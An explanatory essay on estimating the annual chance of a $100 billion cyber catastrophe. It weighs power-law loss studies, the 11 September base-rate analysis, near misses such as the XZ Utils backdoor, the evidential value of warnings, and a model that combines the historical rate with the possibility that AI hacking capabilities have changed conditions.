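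Studies of financial losses also disagree. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and mostly found exponents below 1. With an exponent below 1, the average loss does not stabilise as more data come in, because one new giant loss can outweigh all the earlier ones. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed complaints to the French gendarmerie and found a finite average, which implies an exponent above 1. The two studies covered different kinds of victims, so both could be right about their own data. Neither measured the total cost of an attack that hits thousands of organisations at once.

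*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to that problem. It used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit at least two organisations. It found more than 150 "kittens", events too small to count as catastrophes, and ranked them together with the period's four catastrophes by number of victims. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims was about 5.5 times rarer.

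An event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit data theft might cost $100 billion to $250 billion. The paper estimates that one would happen every 206 years on average, or about 0.5% a year, but this is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A few extremely long estimates raise such an average. Applying the best-fitting exponent directly to the paper's interval of 4.2 years for a MOVEit-sized event gives about 127 years, or 0.8% a year.

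The power law is also in doubt. A log-normal distribution, in which very large events are rarer, fitted the claims slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two distributions can be almost identical for ordinary events but differ greatly at sizes nobody has observed. Criminals and faulty updates caused most of the events in the data, so even a perfect fit to insurance claims might miss a different kind of event, such as a wartime attack on power grids.

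### Was 11 September a statistical surprise?

Terrorism is a useful comparison because an extreme attack did happen. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the RAND-MIPT database, which covers 1968 to 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) removed the September 11 attacks from the data and used the other 13,000 or so deadly attacks to estimate how likely an attack that size had been.

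The chance of at least one such attack in those 40 years was 30 to 35% with a power law, 19% with a stretched exponential and 11% with a log-normal. These figures correspond to roughly 0.3 to 1.1% a year, close to the range for a $100 billion cyber event in the table above. By August 2001, more than thirty years had passed without such an attack, but an analyst would still have been wrong to call one almost impossible.

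The estimate depends heavily on how many attacks there are. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard gave a 4 to 12% chance of another attack on that scale if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, but 19 to 46% if there were 2,000. By the same reasoning, if AI doubled the number of cyberattacks of every size, it would roughly double the annual probability of a catastrophe. If AI multiplied only the minor attacks, which may be happening since Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed flat, that probability wouldn't change.

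A *Discussion* (2014) of the paper questioned whether historical trends alone can predict such rare events. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard replied that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a surprisingly regular pattern, so the frequency of much smaller attacks may give accurate estimates for large ones. Cyber researchers have far less data to test that idea, and most of it predates AI that could run an intrusion.

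### Reasons to discount the record

The best reason to give the record little weight is that conditions have changed. Nearly all of the 35 years without a catastrophe passed before AI could write exploits at expert level. Only about eight months have passed since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, and even if the annual risk had jumped to one in three, there would be a 76% chance of eight months without a catastrophe. The record therefore contains almost no direct evidence about the new conditions.

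A fixed threshold has also become easier to reach. In 1991, $100 billion was about 0.4% of the world's annual output, but it is now less than 0.1%. Dependence on shared software has grown too. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update stopped computers around the world, which no single supplier's mistake could have done in the early 1990s.

Near misses are another reason, because counting only catastrophes makes a narrow escape look the same as a year in which nothing happened. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer traced a half-second delay in logging in to a computer to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. Someone had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer to plant it. The tampered version had reached only a few Linux releases, mostly experimental ones. WannaCry's kill switch was a similar stroke of luck.

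A forecaster could include such cases by counting each as a fraction of an event. If XZ Utils and WannaCry each had a one-in-four chance of becoming a catastrophe (an invented figure), they would add half an event to the record and raise Laplace's estimate from 2.7% to 4.1%. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette recommend learning from near misses, as the nuclear industry does. But people remember escapes because they were dramatic, and almost any incident can look like a near miss to someone who imagines enough changes. The engineer's discovery was also partly evidence of good defence, since anyone could inspect the code.

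Finally, the warnings may have prevented a catastrophe. People had the same argument about the year 2000 problem. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Supporters of the spending said the repairs had worked. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent much less and also had few serious failures. Supporters replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made.

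Whoever is right about 2000, prevention is a weaker reason to discount the cyber record than it seems. If defences kept the risk low for 35 years and remain equally effective, the record is still a good guide to the remaining risk. It becomes misleading only if defenders relax or attackers improve faster than defenders do, and then the reason to raise the estimate is again that conditions have changed.

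### Reasons to trust it

People have said before that a new tool would transform hacking. In 1995, many feared a wave of break-ins when two researchers released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for weaknesses. Metasploit made ready-to-use exploits widely available from 2003. In 2016, Mirai's creator published the code he had used to hijack hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, and in 2017 the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's exploits. All four releases gave less skilled people abilities that had been scarce. The leaked NSA exploits contributed to about $10 billion in damage, but none of the four led to a catastrophe.

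This comparison is a good reason not to assume disaster, but four cases are too few to support much confidence that the next such tool will be safe. Laplace's rule would give it a one-in-six chance of leading to catastrophe, with a 95% upper limit of about 53%. AI also differs from the earlier tools because it does the work itself, including parts that still required an expert in 2017.

There is better evidence that defenders adapt. On Johansmeyer's figures, 82% of losses from cyber catastrophes came between 1998 and 2004, and no event since 2009 has cost as much as the average of $14.8 billion. The early costs are unreliable, but they could hide a rising trend only if they were overstated much more than later ones. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* describes the events of 2023 and 2024 as more frequent but less severe. Internet use grew enormously over the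 whole period, so growing dependence alone doesn't seem to produce ever larger losses. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) lists the reason for the decline, and whether it can last, among the questions that still need serious research.

Defenders can also adapt during an attack. Henderson and colleagues note that as news of NotPetya spread, companies it hadn't reached began switching off their computers. They compare this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when models that ignored changes in behaviour tended to predict too many infections. Such reactions could make the largest events rarer than a power law implies. These reactions help less against an attack that does its damage in minutes, or one that uses malware that lies dormant in thousands of networks and is triggered in all of them at once.

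Motives have changed less than any other factor, so the decades in which capable governments held back from catastrophic attacks are still useful evidence of how states will behave. They are weaker evidence about people who wanted to cause destruction but lacked the skill, because nobody could observe what those people would do if they had it.

### What is a warning worth?

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For a warning, it can be written in terms of odds:

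*odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if a catastrophe is coming / chance of a warning if not)*

If experts warn just as often before quiet years as before catastrophic ones, the fraction equals 1 and the warning changes nothing, however sincere or well informed the experts are. The table starts from a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the coming year and uses invented rates of warning:

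| Chance of a warning before a quiet year | Chance of a warning before a catastrophic year | Ratio | Probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 60% | 6 | 5.7% |
| 2% | 60% | 30 | 23% |

General warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor belong in the top row. If prominent people issued one in, say, 34 of the 35 quiet years, the ratio can't exceed 1.03, because the chance of a warning before a catastrophe is at most 100%. A year without such a warning would be more informative.

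### Are the 2026 warnings different?

A warning is stronger evidence if similar warnings rarely come before years without a catastrophe. Some of the 2026 warnings have deadlines, which most of the earlier ones lacked. A deadline may discourage careless claims because it makes it possible to show that a claim was wrong. Deadlines are most useful after they pass. If the insiders' "major event" and Bridgewater's destabilising attack haven't happened by the end of 2027, readers will have a better idea of how often such people give warnings before years without a catastrophe.

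Measured capabilities are much better evidence than warnings. In earlier decades, people could warn about what hackers might soon be able to do without showing that hackers could do it. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in every completed run, which it could not have done if it were bad at hacking, although the test covered only breaking in. Many of the experts warn because of such tests, so treating the tests and the warnings as separate evidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

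When people act on their own warnings at a financial cost, that can show they believe them. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, which presumably costs them sales. But companies can also take such precautions and then see years pass without a catastrophe. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

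As a group, the 2026 warnings probably belong in the middle two rows of the table. They are more specific than older warnings and rest on better evidence, but there is no record of how often warnings of this quality turn out to be false.

### Combining the old record with new conditions

An estimate doesn't have to accept the record completely or throw it away. It can give some weight to the possibility that AI has changed the conditions and the rest to the possibility that it hasn't:

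*annual probability = (1 − q) × h + q × r*

Here *h* is the historical rate, *q* is the probability that AI has made the historical rate obsolete, and *r* is the annual rate if it has. With a historical rate of 1%, the results are:

| Probability that conditions have changed (*q*) | If the new rate is 3% | If the new rate is 10% | If the new rate is 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
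| 30% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 20.2% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 9.1% | 29.8% |

The answers differ by a factor of 25, although everyone in the table agrees on the historical rate. More research on that rate would do little to settle the difference. With *q* at 30% and *r* at 10%, cutting the historical rate from 1% to 0.2% lowers the result only from 3.7% to 3.1%. Someone who accepts Bridgewater's one in three as the chance of a $100 billion attack has to be nearly certain that conditions have changed, or believe that the new rate is well above a third. At *q* = 60%, the new rate would have to be 54%.

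The old record can still help us choose *r*, because AI has changed only some of the causes of those quiet years. Suppose the historical 1% came from a 10% annual chance that someone attempts a catastrophic attack and a 10% chance that the attempt does $100 billion in damage. If AI raised the chance of an attempt to 60%, the new rate would be 6%. Even if an attempt every year became certain, the rate would be only 10% unless AI also made the damage harder to contain. A forecaster who thinks attackers' lack of skill kept the world safe should therefore choose a much higher *r* than one who credits victims' quick recovery.

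Future years without a catastrophe will also be more informative than past ones. Suppose *q* is 30% today and the next three years pass without a catastrophe. If the new rate is 33% a year, *q* should fall to about 12%, and the annual probability from 10.6% to 4.8%. If the new rate is 10%, *q* should fall only to 24%, and the annual probability from 3.7% to 3.2%. We should therefore have substantial evidence for or against the most alarming forecasts by the end of the decade, but it could take several decades to distinguish an annual risk of 3% from one of 1%.
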